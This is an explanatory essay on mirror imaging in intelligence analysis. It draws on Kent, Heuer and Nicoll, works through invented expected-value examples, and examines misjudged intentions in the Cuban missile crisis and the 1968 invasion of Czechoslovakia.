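# Mirror imaging: misjudging a rival's intentions by assuming it reasons as we do

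## What mirror imaging is and how it produces a wrong estimate

Mirror imaging is the error of assuming that a rival will act as one's own side would in its place. The term comes from intelligence analysis, where people usually make the error while trying to predict whether a government will attack, build a bomb or back down. They often know a lot about the rival's tanks and aircraft but little about what its leaders want, fear and believe, so they substitute their own wants, fears and beliefs. Reviewers and historians have blamed mirror imaging for several surprises, including the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and India's nuclear tests in 1998.

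The problem now extends beyond wars and weapons tests. Americans and Chinese have to guess at each other's reasons for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most mental work, and they have the same kind of gaps in their knowledge to fill. The older cases have the advantage that their outcomes are known.

### How governments estimate intentions

In intelligence work, an estimate is a formal judgement about something not known for certain, such as what a foreign government will do next. Sherman Kent chaired the CIA board that produced these estimates for the American government through most of the 1950s and 1960s. In September 1962 the board judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba. A few weeks later, an American spy plane photographed them there. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), Kent tried to explain the mistake,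 starting with the three kinds of statement that go into any estimate.

Some statements are fact. The Soviets had a long-range jet bomber, the Bison, and Western observers had photographed it in the air and on the ground. Other statements concern things that are knowable but that we don't know. Some official in Moscow could have given the exact number of Bisons, but Washington had to calculate it, and in 1964 the CIA and the Air Force still had different answers. The remaining statements are guesses about things no one knows, such as how many bombers of a newer type the Soviets will have in five years, because they are beyond human control or the people in control haven't decided yet. Kent compared this to asking a man what he plans to do with next year's holidays, writing down the answer, and asking him again in a year.

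A rival's intentions are hard to estimate because they may be secret, or they may be unknown to anyone, even the rival's leader. A spy or an intercepted cable might reveal a decision the leader has already made, but not one he hasn't made yet. He may be putting the question off, or he may decide this year and reverse himself next year, and an outside analyst usually can't tell which.

Intelligence services therefore treat a rival's intentions separately from its capabilities, meaning what its forces could do if ordered. Capabilities are easier to judge. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book the CIA published for its own analysts, Heuer (1999) gives the combat readiness of an army division as an example of an easy problem, because the rules for judging it are well established and two trained people with the same data will reach much the same result. Forecasting a foreign government's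 politics is harder, because the answer depends at least as much on the analyst's picture of how that government works as on incoming reports, and the analyst may never have put that picture into words.

Kent considered two ways an analyst could avoid guessing a rival's intentions, and disliked both. One is to list everything the rival might do, which doesn't help an official who has to prepare for something in particular. The other is to assume the worst on every count. Readers of worst-case estimates either stop paying attention, and so ignore the warning that matters, or get frightened and do something drastic. That leaves what Kent called "analogy, extrapolation, logic, and judgment". Logic needs premises, and the analyst has to supply any premise about the rival that the evidence doesn't.

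Kent also set out the premises he thought safe: the other man is in his right mind, can't decide on a whim because he has to talk to advisers, knows his country's traditional interests, and is well informed. These premises narrow the range of likely actions a good deal, and Kent pointed to hundreds of cases in which estimates had been right. But an analyst still has to interpret each premise. An American who hears "well informed" pictures a leader reading his ambassadors' reports. Kent later wondered whether Soviet leaders gave those reports little weight compared with stolen documents. If so, Washington could consider a leader badly informed even though he was well informed by Moscow's standards.

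### What Heuer and Nicoll meant by it

Heuer defines mirror imaging as filling gaps in the analyst's knowledge by assuming that the other side will probably do something "because that is how the US would act under similar circumstances". Signs of it include sentences that begin "if I were running the Indian Government" or in which the analyst imagines himself working for Russian intelligence. In Heuer's example, American intelligence found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa in 1977. Many analysts dismissed it because they thought South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. Heuer adds that the people who knew least about South Africa were especially prone to this. South Africa went on to build six nuclear weapons, which its president disclosed in 1993.

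Heuer's definition includes a concession that later writers tend to omit. If the analyst can't find out what the other government is thinking, mirror imaging "may be the only alternative", but the analyst should never place much confidence in the result. On this view, the analysts of 1977 could reasonably have started from the thought that they wouldn't want a bomb if they were in Pretoria's position. Their mistake was to set aside a physical test site because of that thought.

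The British definition is a little older. In 1980 the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the body that brings together the heads of Britain's intelligence agencies and senior officials from the policy departments, took on Douglas Nicoll, a veteran of British intelligence, to study how well it had predicted foreign acts of aggression. He worked through seven cases in detail and identified six pitfalls. Michael Goodman, a historian of intelligence at King's College London, sets them out in Engelsberg Ideas' *The Joint Intelligence Committee*:

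- Mirror imaging: believing that the adversary would do what Britain would do if it faced exactly the same scenario.
- Transferred judgement: assuming that a foreign aggressor reckons the military balance, and so its chances of victory, as Britain would in its position.
- Perseveration: letting the assessments made at the start of a crisis colour the later ones, even after contrary evidence turns up.
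- War as a deliberate act: countries don't just slide into war, and at some point somebody decides to start one. The trap is to forget this.
- Coverage: low-priority countries get little collection, so there is little to assess them with.
- Deception: the adversary is doing what it can to confuse you.

Nicoll had good reason to list transferred judgement separately from mirror imaging, even though it could be called a special case, because an analyst can commit either error without the other. Suppose an analyst knows that a foreign leader is desperate to recover a lost province and would accept terrible casualties to get it. He hasn't projected his own country's goals, but he may still assume that the leader's generals have advised, as British generals would, that the attack will fail. Another analyst might have the generals' exact opinion and still go wrong by assuming that no one starts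 a war he expects to lose. To correct transferred judgement, an analyst needs to know what the rival's staff officers think, whereas correcting mirror imaging in Nicoll's narrower sense requires knowing which outcomes the leader would find intolerable.

The JIC discussed Nicoll's report on 4 March 1982 and declared itself alert to the lessons. By 1 April the prime minister had read the report and thought it "excellent", according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's list of the committee's minutes. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands the next day, and the JIC drew considerable criticism for not having warned of it. The episode proves little about the report, which had only four weeks to change how the committee thought, but it does suggest that knowing the names of the pitfalls is weak protection against them.

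According to a note of a talk by Goodman (2021), *The Joint Intelligence Committee and Reading the Russian Mindset*, Nicoll held that attempts to see through the other side's eyes can't be reliable, because nobody escapes his own mindset. That is a problem for the standard advice to put yourself in the other man's place and see the world as he does. Kent called this the first rule of estimating and was furious with critics who presented it to him as new. Yet Heuer treats "if I were running the Indian Government" as mirror imaging, even though it appears to be an attempt to follow Kent's rule.

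An analyst can imagine himself in the rival's position, and this works to the extent that he has replaced his own information, fears and ambitions with the rival's. Whatever he hasn't replaced is still his own, and he can't tell from the exercise which parts those are.

### Rationality, ethnocentrism and Bronfenbrenner's mirror

People often confuse three other ideas with mirror imaging. The most important is the rational-actor assumption, which treats a government as a single decision-maker that picks the best means to its ends. The assumption does not specify those ends, so an analyst can hold it and still be right about a government whose aims he finds appalling.

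*In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay by Davis, who analysed and taught analysis at the CIA for half a century. Davis calls mirror imaging "the rationality or coherence bias". He observes that experts on a country resent the charge because they have spent years studying its leaders' speeches and biographies, and that effort is usually good enough. But some gaps remain, and because people want a coherent story, the experts fill them with what would make sense to them as "American-trained rationalists". Davis contrasts this with forms of rationality that are egocentric, self-deluding or self-destructive. Leaders who think in these ways are still reasoning, so the analyst's error is to assume that they start from the analyst's own premises, not to assume that they reason at all.

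The distinction matters because a rival will look irrational to an analyst who is wrong about its aims. In Engelsberg Ideas, Goodman describes how the JIC struggled with this problem during the early Cold War, when its forecasts had to assume some level of rationality but it believed it was dealing with essentially irrational actors. An analyst who reaches that point might do better to check whether he has misjudged the rival's aims before concluding that the rival is irrational.

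Ethnocentrism is a wider concept than mirror imaging. Booth's *Strategy and Ethnocentrism* (1979) studied how cultural distortions had affected both the theory and the conduct of strategy. Its chapters run from threat assessment to the problems of strategic theorising, so predicting a rival's next move is only part of its subject. Rob Johnston, an anthropologist who spent two years observing American intelligence agencies, uses the word in its anthropological sense in the CIA's *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005), to mean judging other societies by the standards of one's own, which includes projecting one's own ways of thinking onto them. A general who despises a foreign army because its soldiers don't drill like his is ethnocentric but isn't mirror imaging, since he has assumed that they are unlike him.

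Johnston's best example of the overlap is his own mistake. As an American college student in the spring of 1989, he watched the protests in Tiananmen Square and expected talks and concessions. He could not imagine that the people of Beijing wouldn't help the students, or that soldiers would shoot. Years later, he and his wife interviewed hundreds of people in and around the city. Many remembered the Cultural Revolution of the 1960s, when students with banners and slogans had helped bring on a decade of chaos that, as they recalled it, the army ended. They didn't approve of killing students, but the prospect of another such upheaval disturbed them more.

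He had misunderstood even the word "democracy" on the banners. In a 1987 Chinese survey of 1,373 people that Johnston cites, 6.6 per cent took it to mean that people elect their leaders and 3.4 per cent that power is limited and divided. A quarter took it to mean guidance by the centre, meaning the party. The interviews are somewhat weaker evidence, because people in Beijing had reasons to be careful about what they told two American researchers about 1989, but the survey was done before the killings and supports the same conclusion.

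Johnston also complains that "mirror imaging" is a misnomer, since a mirror reverses what it shows. The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner had used the metaphor more literally. He travelled in the Soviet Union in 1960, talking to people in Russian, and the following year published an article on the "mirror image" in Soviet-American relations. He reported that Soviet citizens and Americans described each other's governments in much the same way, as aggressors that deceived their own people and could not be trusted. This is close to the opposite of assuming that the other side is like us. But a person can do both at once, by thinking Soviet leaders wicked and still assuming that they weigh the losses from a war as American leaders would.

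### A wrong estimate in numbers

A made-up case shows how the error works when everyone's arithmetic is correct. A government is deciding whether to attack its neighbour. Put all the outcomes on one scale of how good they would be for that government's leaders. A foreign analyst looks at the country, sees peace and a leadership securely in office, and sets the status quo at 0. He puts victory at +40, with a probability of 0.2, and defeat at −60, with the remaining 0.8. The value of attacking is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

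0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × (−60) = 8 − 48 = −40

Attacking is 40 points worse than sitting still. The analyst concludes that it would be irrational and tells his government that it is unlikely.

The leaders themselves think they are already losing. As they see it, the lost territory is becoming harder to recover, the army is restless, and another quiet year may end their rule, so they value the status quo at −50. They would also be satisfied with seizing a strip of land and forcing a negotiation, without conquering anyone. They value that outcome at +30 and give it even odds. They still value defeat at −60.

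0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (−60) = 15 − 30 = −15

This prospect is poor but well above −50, so they attack. Both sides used the same formula, which means the rational-actor assumption held throughout.

It helps to correct the analyst's figures one piece at a time.

| Status quo as seen by | Attack as seen by | Value of waiting | Value of attacking | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Analyst | 0 | −40 | Wait |
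| Analyst | Rival | 0 | −15 | Wait |
| Rival | Analyst | −50 | −40 | Attack |
| Rival | Rival | −50 | −15 | Attack |

If a spy brings the analyst the rival's war plan, including its limited aim and its generals' opinion of their chances, he no longer assumes that the rival judges the war as he does, but he still predicts peace. He would correctly predict an attack if he kept his own gloomy view of the war and learned only how bad the present looks to the rival's government. On his original figures, a government would need a 60 per cent chance of victory before attacking made sense. On the rival's figures, anything above about 11 per cent is enough, so he would not need to settle whether the true chance is 20 or 50 per cent.

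That result depends on the numbers. If the rival's status quo is worth −30, the analyst has to correct his values for both attacking and waiting before he predicts an attack. But an error in the value of waiting is likely to go unnoticed. Analysts study the attack because their job is to warn of attacks, and doing nothing hardly looks like an option with a value, particularly to someone whose own country is comfortable.

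Something like this happened over the Falklands. Goodman and Omand's *What Analysts Need to Understand* describes a course for experienced British analysts that draws on Lawrence Freedman's work on the war. Argentine intelligence wrongly concluded that a British nuclear-powered submarine was leaving Gibraltar for the South Atlantic. The British government was not unhappy about this, since it expected a submarine to deter an attack. But the report lowered the value of attacking later, which made waiting worse, so the junta sped up its invasion plans to land before the supposed reinforcements arrived. The JIC had not foreseen this response.

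### What happens to the warnings

How far later reports correct an analyst's estimate depends on where he started. Two analysts might receive the same report, of a kind five times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule for combining old belief with new evidence, each should multiply his odds of an attack by five.

The analyst who found attack irrational had put its probability at 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49. The report raises his odds to 5 to 49, or about 9 per cent. His colleague, who had asked how the status quo looked to the rival, had started at 20 per cent, or 1 to 4. Her odds rise to 5 to 4, or about 56 per cent, so she now thinks war more likely than not. He still thinks it a remote possibility, and would need three such independent reports in all to get past even odds. He updated correctly on the report, but his mistake was to turn "we wouldn't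 do that" into a 2 per cent chance beforehand.

In practice the estimate tends to be worse, because the assumption also affects how the analyst reads the evidence. Goodman and Omand teach this with a fable adapted from Bertrand Russell, in which some chickens spy on the farmer and intercept an order for much more chicken food. The order is about equally likely whether he plans to treat them properly at last or to fatten them for slaughter, so each chicken reads it according to what it already thinks of farmers. Troops massing at a border can be just as ambiguous if the analyst can think of a harmless reason for them. Suppose he decides they are probably on exercise, and so treats each report as only one and a half times likelier if an attack is coming than if it isn't. Three reports then raise his estimate of the chance of attack from 2 per cent to a little over 6, whereas giving them their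 full weight would have raised it to 72.

Heuer similarly explains that beliefs about a country form a mind-set, a working model of how things normally go there, and that analysts can't do without one. They easily absorb information that fits the model, but tend to overlook, distort or explain away information that doesn't, without realizing it.

Davis, in the essay that Bruce reprinted, gives an example of warnings going this way. The man who supervised the CIA's Arab-Israeli military analysts in 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, recalled a decade later that his analysts had been alert to the chance of war but had agreed not to panic until they saw a certain sign, X. When X happened, they decided to wait for Y, and after Y they preferred not to get ahead of the Israelis until they saw Z. "By the time we saw 'Z,' the war was under way," he said. This is one man's recollection, and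 Davis concedes that anecdotes are no substitute for systematic study. The pattern still matters because each postponement would have sounded prudent at the time.

Procedure can add to the delay. Kent's board would reopen a finished estimate only if the new evidence was firm and pointed to a significant departure from the old judgement. Raising a "probably" to an "almost certainly" didn't normally qualify. The rule was sensible, because otherwise the board would have been revising its papers daily, and urgent reports reached officials by a separate route. But a shift from 2 to 9 per cent would hardly meet that standard, and an analyst who starts low enough can make several such shifts in a row without anyone reissuing the paper.

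The low starting figure is also hard to argue with because it has a good record. According to Goodman in Engelsberg Ideas, the JIC in December 1951 reviewed almost five years of its judgements of Communist intentions. It counted 33 that had proved right, or at least not yet wrong, and three that had proved wrong, including the judgement that China would stay out of the Korean War. Goodman also quotes a Foreign Office analyst who denied every year for most of the first half of the twentieth century that war was about to break out, and was wrong only in 1914 and 1939. Someone with that record has had very little practice at noticing when a rival's reasons have changed.

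### Four things an analyst can project

Saying that an analyst "mirror imaged" doesn't identify his specific mistake. In the worked example, he could have adopted his own side's outlook without noticing at several points, which fall into four categories.

One is risk tolerance. The sum values a gamble at its average outcome, but real leaders often don't. Given the same choice between a certain −50 and an even chance of +30 or −60, one leader may accept the certain loss while another gambles. An analyst from a cautious government is apt to assume that the rival is cautious too.

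An analyst can judge a rival's appetite for risk correctly and still be wrong about how bad defeat would be for the rival, how likely defeat is, or how much harm the rival would suffer by doing nothing. Transferred judgement can affect the estimate of likelihood, because the analyst may assume that the rival sees the same odds.

Mirror imaging can also mislead an analyst about a rival's goals. The analyst in the example assumed the rival would fight for victory, but it wanted a strip of land and a negotiation. The Americans who saw no use for a South African bomb made the simplest form of this mistake, because they considered only the uses they would have had for one.

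The last is the rival's view of us, which is easy to miss because it is included in what looks like a purely military probability. Suppose the rival's generals think their limited attack has a 0.8 chance of working if the analyst's country stays out and a 0.2 chance if it intervenes, and they think intervention is as likely as not. Averaging the two gives 0.5, the figure the rival used. The analyst knows that his government would intervene. It doesn't occur to him that anyone could doubt it, so he uses 0.2 and treats it as a fact about the balance of forces.

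## Assuming a rival weighs risk as we do: Cuba, 1962

American analysts failed to predict that the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba because they thought that doing so, 90 miles from Florida, was too dangerous for Moscow to try. Most of the evidence suggests that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried it because he thought the odds of success were better than the analysts did, rather than because he was more willing to take risks.

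### The board's argument

In the first half of 1962, about two shiploads of Soviet arms a month reached Cuba, where Fidel Castro's government had defeated an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs the year before. The traffic soared from late July, and *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022) counts 125 voyages with military cargo in about three months. On 29 August a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, photographed launch sites for anti-aircraft missiles. President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow on 4 and 13 September not to put offensive missiles in Cuba, and Kent's board had to judge whether Moscow would do so anyway.

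The answer came on 19 September in CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), better known by its number, SNIE 85-3-62. On missiles, the board argued roughly as follows:

1. Moscow values Cuba mainly for political reasons, and is sending arms to protect Castro from an American attempt to overthrow him.
2. An offensive base might provoke the United States to intervene, which would defeat that purpose.
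3. The Soviets "evidently recognize" this.
4. Medium-range missiles would bring Moscow a considerable military advantage, but would require it to accept far more risk than it ever had.
5. Missiles would therefore be incompatible with Soviet practice, and with Soviet policy "as we presently estimate it".

The board took the possibility seriously. Richard Lehman, a CIA officer who reviewed the agency's performance that November, quotes parts of the full text in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (1962). The board saw that missiles in Cuba could make up for the small number of long-range ones in the Soviet Union, and that defying the Americans would be worth a good deal to Moscow "if they could get away with it". But it thought the Soviets would "almost certainly" conclude that they couldn't. The board had a fair idea of what Khrushchev stood to gain, and its case that he wouldn't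 send missiles rested on its view of how he expected Washington to respond.

It had no evidence about that. Kent later said that the analysts instead considered how angry Americans had been since Castro took power, and "estimated that the Soviets must be aware" of it. The analysts in Washington had watched that anger grow, but they had no report that Khrushchev saw it too.

The analysts did have evidence of Soviet caution: more than a decade of Cold War crises, and Moscow's record of never stationing such missiles even in its East European satellites. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because past caution shows how a government behaves when it thinks a risk is high. It helps with Cuba only if Moscow thought the risk there was high too. Some of the evidence was also the board's own earlier opinion, so by September "Soviet policy as we presently estimate it" partly meant what the board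 had written before. In a previous estimate on the Caribbean, excerpted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the analysts had judged that the value of Soviet bases there, "in Soviet eyes", would probably not override the risks. On 1 August 1962 they added that the Soviets would almost certainly never risk their own safety for Cuba's sake.

Lehman called the judgement about risk "gravely in error" and noted that nearly everyone in American intelligence had shared it. He also found a sign that the Soviets had already broken their cautious pattern. Over the summer, Indonesia had come close to war with the Netherlands, an American ally, over West New Guinea. Moscow sped up its arms deliveries to Indonesia and let Soviet personnel operate some of the weapons. Six submarines with Soviet crews went on war patrol under nominal Indonesian command. Lehman conceded that the danger was far smaller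 than in Cuba, and he was writing after the missiles were discovered. But the Indonesian episode was a month old when the board finished its estimate, and analysts could have noticed it without a theory of how Khrushchev thought.

Better photographs probably wouldn't have corrected the estimate. Absher (2009), who was a junior analyst in Kent's office in 1962, writes in his memoir and study *Mind-Sets and Missiles* that the staff assumed U-2s had been searching Cuba and finding no missile sites. But none flew over or near the island between 5 and 26 September, partly because of bad weather and partly because senior officials feared losing one to the new anti-aircraft missiles. The mistaken assumption must have made the staff more confident. Still, Lehman worked out that the first missile equipment could not have reached its sites before about 17 September, so even a perfect search would have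 had only two days to find it before the board's paper was approved.

### Kent's defence

Kent admitted that the forecast was wrong, but he still defended the method. The board had missed the missiles because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Kent still thought an estimator could be fairly sure of a foreign leader who met his four conditions (sanity, advisers, a sense of the national interest and good information). If such a leader suddenly does something that looks suicidal, and no spy has reported it in advance, the estimator will probably misjudge him every time. Kent thought red teams, groups told to think as the enemy would, were no remedy.

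He even claimed a kind of vindication, because the board had judged the American mood correctly when Khrushchev had not. Kennedy reacted much as the board had said he would, and on 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would remove the missiles.

That is true, but the board's job was to predict what Moscow would do, including its mistakes. An analyst who knows that a move would be a mistake can predict how it is likely to end. To judge how likely the rival is to make it, he also has to know whether the rival thinks it's a mistake.

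Later evidence doesn't support Kent's four conditions well either. Absher recounts that in May 1962 Khrushchev sounded out two senior colleagues about putting missiles in Cuba. Anastas Mikoyan, the first deputy prime minister, doubted that the operation would stay secret or that the Americans would accept the missiles. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, was "absolutely certain" that they would cause a political explosion in the United States. In June the Presidium, the top Soviet leadership, approved the plan unanimously.

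Khrushchev was in his right mind, he consulted, he had some idea of his country's interests, and his foreign minister told him directly what Kent's board believed. The conditions held well enough, yet he went ahead. Kent had pictured "an aberrant faction of the leadership" winning a temporary victory, but by Khrushchev's own account the idea was his. Kent's suspicion that Moscow neglected its ambassadors' reports doesn't explain much either, because a warning did reach Khrushchev from someone more senior than any ambassador. He discounted it, as he was free to do even though he had to consult his advisers.

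### The Russian-speaking Westerner

The best-known reply to Kent appeared in the CIA's own journal. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, argued that Kent's colleagues had never examined their assumption that a Soviet decision-maker was "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" with a sound grasp of American public opinion. Nothing in Kent's article suggests that anyone had tested whether Moscow understood how Americans felt about Castro.

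Absher's recollections support this. Just before the estimate went up for approval, Kent gathered his whole staff and asked each person by name whether the Soviets were putting missiles in Cuba. The discussion focused on whether there was enough evidence. Kent told them they couldn't forecast missiles just because Khrushchev was "a son-of-a-bitch", since the president already knew that. Absher remembers an underlying assumption that Khrushchev must have understood Kennedy's resolve "the way we did", and doesn't remember anyone questioning it.

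Smith's phrase is a good one, but he combines two charges that should be considered separately. He calls Kent's reasoning an example of the rational-actor fallacy, but the missiles could be a rational choice for someone who expected the Americans to tolerate them. "Western" isn't quite right either, because Mikoyan and Gromyko were lifelong Communists and expected much the same American reaction as the board did. The imaginary Russian in the estimate resembled several real ones but differed from Khrushchev in what he expected of the United States.

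Smith suggests that if the analysts had checked their assumptions, Washington might have told Moscow explicitly how it felt, though he doubts this would have changed much. Kennedy had already issued two public warnings before the board finished, and the first large pieces of missile equipment had probably landed by 8 September. The check would have been more useful to Kennedy, because it would have shown him that the forecast depended on Khrushchev knowing how Kennedy would react, and that nobody had any evidence that Khrushchev knew.

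### What Khrushchev thought he was risking

In his memoirs, as Absher summarizes them, Khrushchev gave three reasons for sending the missiles: to protect Cuba from a second invasion, even up the balance of power, and protect Soviet prestige in Latin America. The plan called for 40 missiles, plus reserves, which would have doubled the number of Soviet missiles able to reach the American mainland. Absher thinks this doubling was the main attraction. Smith, following the historian John Lewis Gaddis, ranks the fear of losing Cuba above the strategic gain.

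Khrushchev's memoirs can't settle whether he sent the missiles to save Castro. He had to withdraw them while Castro stayed in power, so he had every reason to say that saving Castro had been his aim. Still, the fear of an American invasion had some basis. Since November 1961 Kennedy's government had been running Operation Mongoose, a covert campaign to overthrow Castro that eventually employed some 600 CIA staff and at least 4,000 contract personnel. Khrushchev admitted that he had no documents showing a planned invasion, but said he didn't need any because he knew the "class blindness" of the United States.

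Whichever motive came first, Khrushchev seems to have thought the operation fairly safe. In *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964), the CIA's research staff tried to work out why he had considered his conduct rational. They concluded that he expected the Americans to acquiesce whenever they found out. If they didn't, he thought they would at most blockade the island, and he could then draw them into negotiations while work on the bases continued. If that failed too, he believed he could withdraw the missiles and very probably still save Cuba. Kennedy's refusal to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion and his acceptance of the Berlin Wall had encouraged him. The staff thought this record suggested a marginal possibility of success, which Khrushchev wishfully took for a probability.

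The staff, working without Soviet files, warned that almost every question about Soviet motives had at least two defensible answers. Absher, who had Soviet testimony to draw on, gives a similar account, in which Khrushchev meant to keep the missiles secret until after the American elections in November and then announce them in a letter. He expected Kennedy to accept them, as the Soviets had accepted American missiles in Turkey. If he reasoned this way, Khrushchev was also mirror imaging, because he assumed Kennedy would respond as the Soviets had.

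Gaddis, by contrast, describes Khrushchev as seeing the United States as aggressive, not weak. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a power willing to invade a poorly defended island might leave it alone once the island had working nuclear missiles. Smith reports that Khrushchev made this calculation. The board had considered missiles only as a provocation, and Kent conceded that his analysts never asked whether Moscow might see them as a stronger deterrent than the anti-aircraft weapons already arriving.

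Even so, Khrushchev was willing to take risks. The CIA researchers thought that Kennedy's warning of 4 September had shaken his confidence, but he continued the operation. Three days after the warning, according to Absher, he authorized sending short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. A more cautious leader might have turned the ships around, but by then Khrushchev was far into an operation he had approved when he thought the risk was low.

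### How McCone got it right

One senior American, CIA director John McCone, did predict the missiles. McCone, who was Kent's superior, raised the possibility on 10 August and kept pressing it by cable from his honeymoon in France. As Kent told his staff, McCone had no information that they lacked. If McCone made his prediction by seeing the world as Khrushchev did, Kent was wrong to think that nobody could have done so.

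On 31 October, McCone copied his September cables into a memo, *Soviet MRBMs in Cuba* (an MRBM is a medium-range ballistic missile). He argued mainly from the money and effort that Cuba's air defenses required. On 23 August he had asked what so many anti-aircraft missiles could be for if not to hide something. On 10 September he cabled that it was "difficult for me to rationalize extensive costly defenses being established in Cuba", and suggested that their purpose was to keep American planes away while ballistic missiles went in. He gave the same account in a 1988 interview quoted by Absher, saying that the anti-aircraft missiles weren't protecting airfields, so they must have been there "to blind us".

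The board's answer is in the State Department's *Telegram 75341 from McCone, September 11* (1962), which was sent to McCone despite its title. The analysts thought other explanations for the defences were more reasonable, and that the Soviets would probably not consider an offensive build-up worth the danger of American intervention. They also said that Cuba was "leaking like sieve" to observers on the ground, and that a government planning something secret would have cracked down on refugees and travel.

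That reply was reasonable. Lehman's review mentions that Moscow was already supplying anti-aircraft missiles to Indonesia, Egypt and Iraq, and no ballistic missiles had followed. McCone's argument would have wrongly predicted them in all three countries. McCone could answer that the defences in Cuba were more extensive, and he did say they seemed to exceed those of most Soviet satellite states.

He was also only partly right about what the defences were for. They did surround the areas where the ballistic missiles were going. But Heitchue writes that the Soviets made no attempt to hide the missile sites from the air, and nobody fired at the U-2 that finally flew over one on 14 October. The anti-aircraft missiles kept American planes away for weeks mainly because officials in Washington were afraid of them.

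In another cable, on 16 September, McCone recalled visiting the American Thor missiles in Britain and Jupiters in Italy, and said he could "envisage a Soviet plan" to deliver missiles in packages that crews could make ready within hours of clearing a site. He was using American practice to infer how the Soviets might deploy missiles, not whether they would. In a further cable on 20 September, after reading the board's conclusions, he objected that a base in Cuba would give Moscow a "most important and effective trading position" in other disputes, so Moscow might take an unexpected risk.

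This last cable comes closest to explaining Soviet reasoning, but it is one sentence long and the idea was familiar in Washington. According to McCone's notes of two August meetings, in CIA's *Prelude to Crisis*, American officials were already connecting Cuba with Berlin and with American missiles in Turkey. A month after the cable, McCone was much more specific. In a paper of 17 October, reprinted by Teaching American History as *Memorandum for Discussion During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he listed the purposes of the missiles as giving Cuba a means of retaliation, strengthening the Soviet capacity to strike the United States, and impressing Latin America. These nearly match the reasons in Khrushchev's memoirs, but by then the CIA had the photographs. McCone also claimed in the paper to have predicted the missiles in at least a dozen reports, though in the cables he had written of a "hunch"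 and of what seemed "quite possible".

On this evidence, McCone mostly asked what would make such an expensive purchase sensible to a planner like himself. This was mirror imaging, but it led him to the right conclusion. Heitchue thinks he relied only on his instincts and fears, and Smith cites a scholarly study that found no general lesson in his dissent. These judgments may be slightly harsh, because McCone never claimed to know how Moscow rated American resolve, and he allowed that a big enough prize might tempt a careful government. The board had treated both questions as settled. Still, one correct hunch is no reason to think McCone understood Khrushchev better than Kent's Soviet specialists did.

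### The projected part

Some invented figures help separate boldness from other possible differences between Khrushchev and the board. Cuba without missiles scores 0, and missiles that the Americans accept score +50. The board pictures failure as an American invasion that takes the island from Moscow and perhaps starts a wider war, which scores −150, and it gives acceptance a 5 per cent chance. Khrushchev pictures failure as an embarrassing withdrawal that leaves Castro in place, which scores −10, and he gives acceptance a 70 per cent chance.

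Board: 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × (−150) = −140

Khrushchev: 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × (−10) = +32

Both sums use simple averaging to account for risk, but they lead to opposite forecasts. With these numbers, an analyst who corrected only the odds would get −10, and one who corrected only the harm from failure would get −7, so either would still have forecast no missiles. To forecast the missiles, an analyst needed to see both that Khrushchev expected the Americans to give way and that he expected to suffer little if they didn't.

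Both of those are beliefs about the United States. The board understood what Moscow stood to gain and knew that it feared for Castro. But the board projected its own knowledge of how Washington would respond, assuming that any well-informed person must share it. This is closely related to transferred judgement, except that the misjudgement concerned a government's resolve rather than the military balance. Khrushchev may also have been bolder than the analysts thought, but they could have judged his nerve correctly and still failed to predict the missiles.

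They may have been too sure of how the United States would respond. On 21 August, according to McCone's notes, which the CIA later published, senior officials met and discussed what to do if the Soviets put ballistic missiles in Cuba. Some felt that a blockade of Cuba would automatically bring a blockade of Berlin, and that an attack on a missile site would bring Soviet action against American bases in Turkey and Italy. McCone noted a reluctance to commit military forces, and the officials did not choose a course of action at the meeting.

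## Assuming a rival counts the costs and odds of war as we do: 1968, 1973 and 2022

Analysts saw troops gathering before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Each time, many told their governments that an attack was unlikely because it would do the attacker too much harm or wouldn't work. They were often right about the harm. Mirror imaging explains a good part of the mistake in 1968 and 2022, but much less of it in 1973, when Israeli analysts had taken their main premise from the Egyptians themselves.

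### Czechoslovakia: a price Moscow was willing to pay

Alexander Dubček became head of the Czechoslovak Communist Party in January 1968, and by April he was promising to reform the whole political system. The leaders of East Germany, Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria urged Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to stop him. In June the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, held exercises that brought over 25,000 troops into Czechoslovakia, which had no Soviet garrison.

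The JIC had no direct intelligence about what Brezhnev would do next. According to Engelsberg Ideas, the committee expected an invasion to provoke a hostile reaction worldwide, and it thought Brezhnev's priority was détente, the easing of relations with the West. The committee considered military intervention unlikely but couldn't exclude it. Foreign Office analysts agreed, according to the note of Goodman's talk, because they thought sending in tanks would be counterproductive. When more troops massed around the border in late July, the committee interpreted the new exercises as a war of nerves against Dubček. On the night of 20 August, a quarter of a million soldiers began to cross the border.

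The committee's premises were mostly true. The Soviet Union was pursuing trade with the West, a European security conference and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the British Foreign Office history *Soviet forces invade Czechoslovakia, 20 to 21 August 1968* (2018). Six weeks after the invasion, NATO's *Political Implications of the Czechoslovakia Crisis* (1968) judged that Soviet leaders had known, at least in general terms, how much they would damage their foreign relations, the international communist movement and their image of respectability. The JIC and the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, seem to have expected much the same costs.

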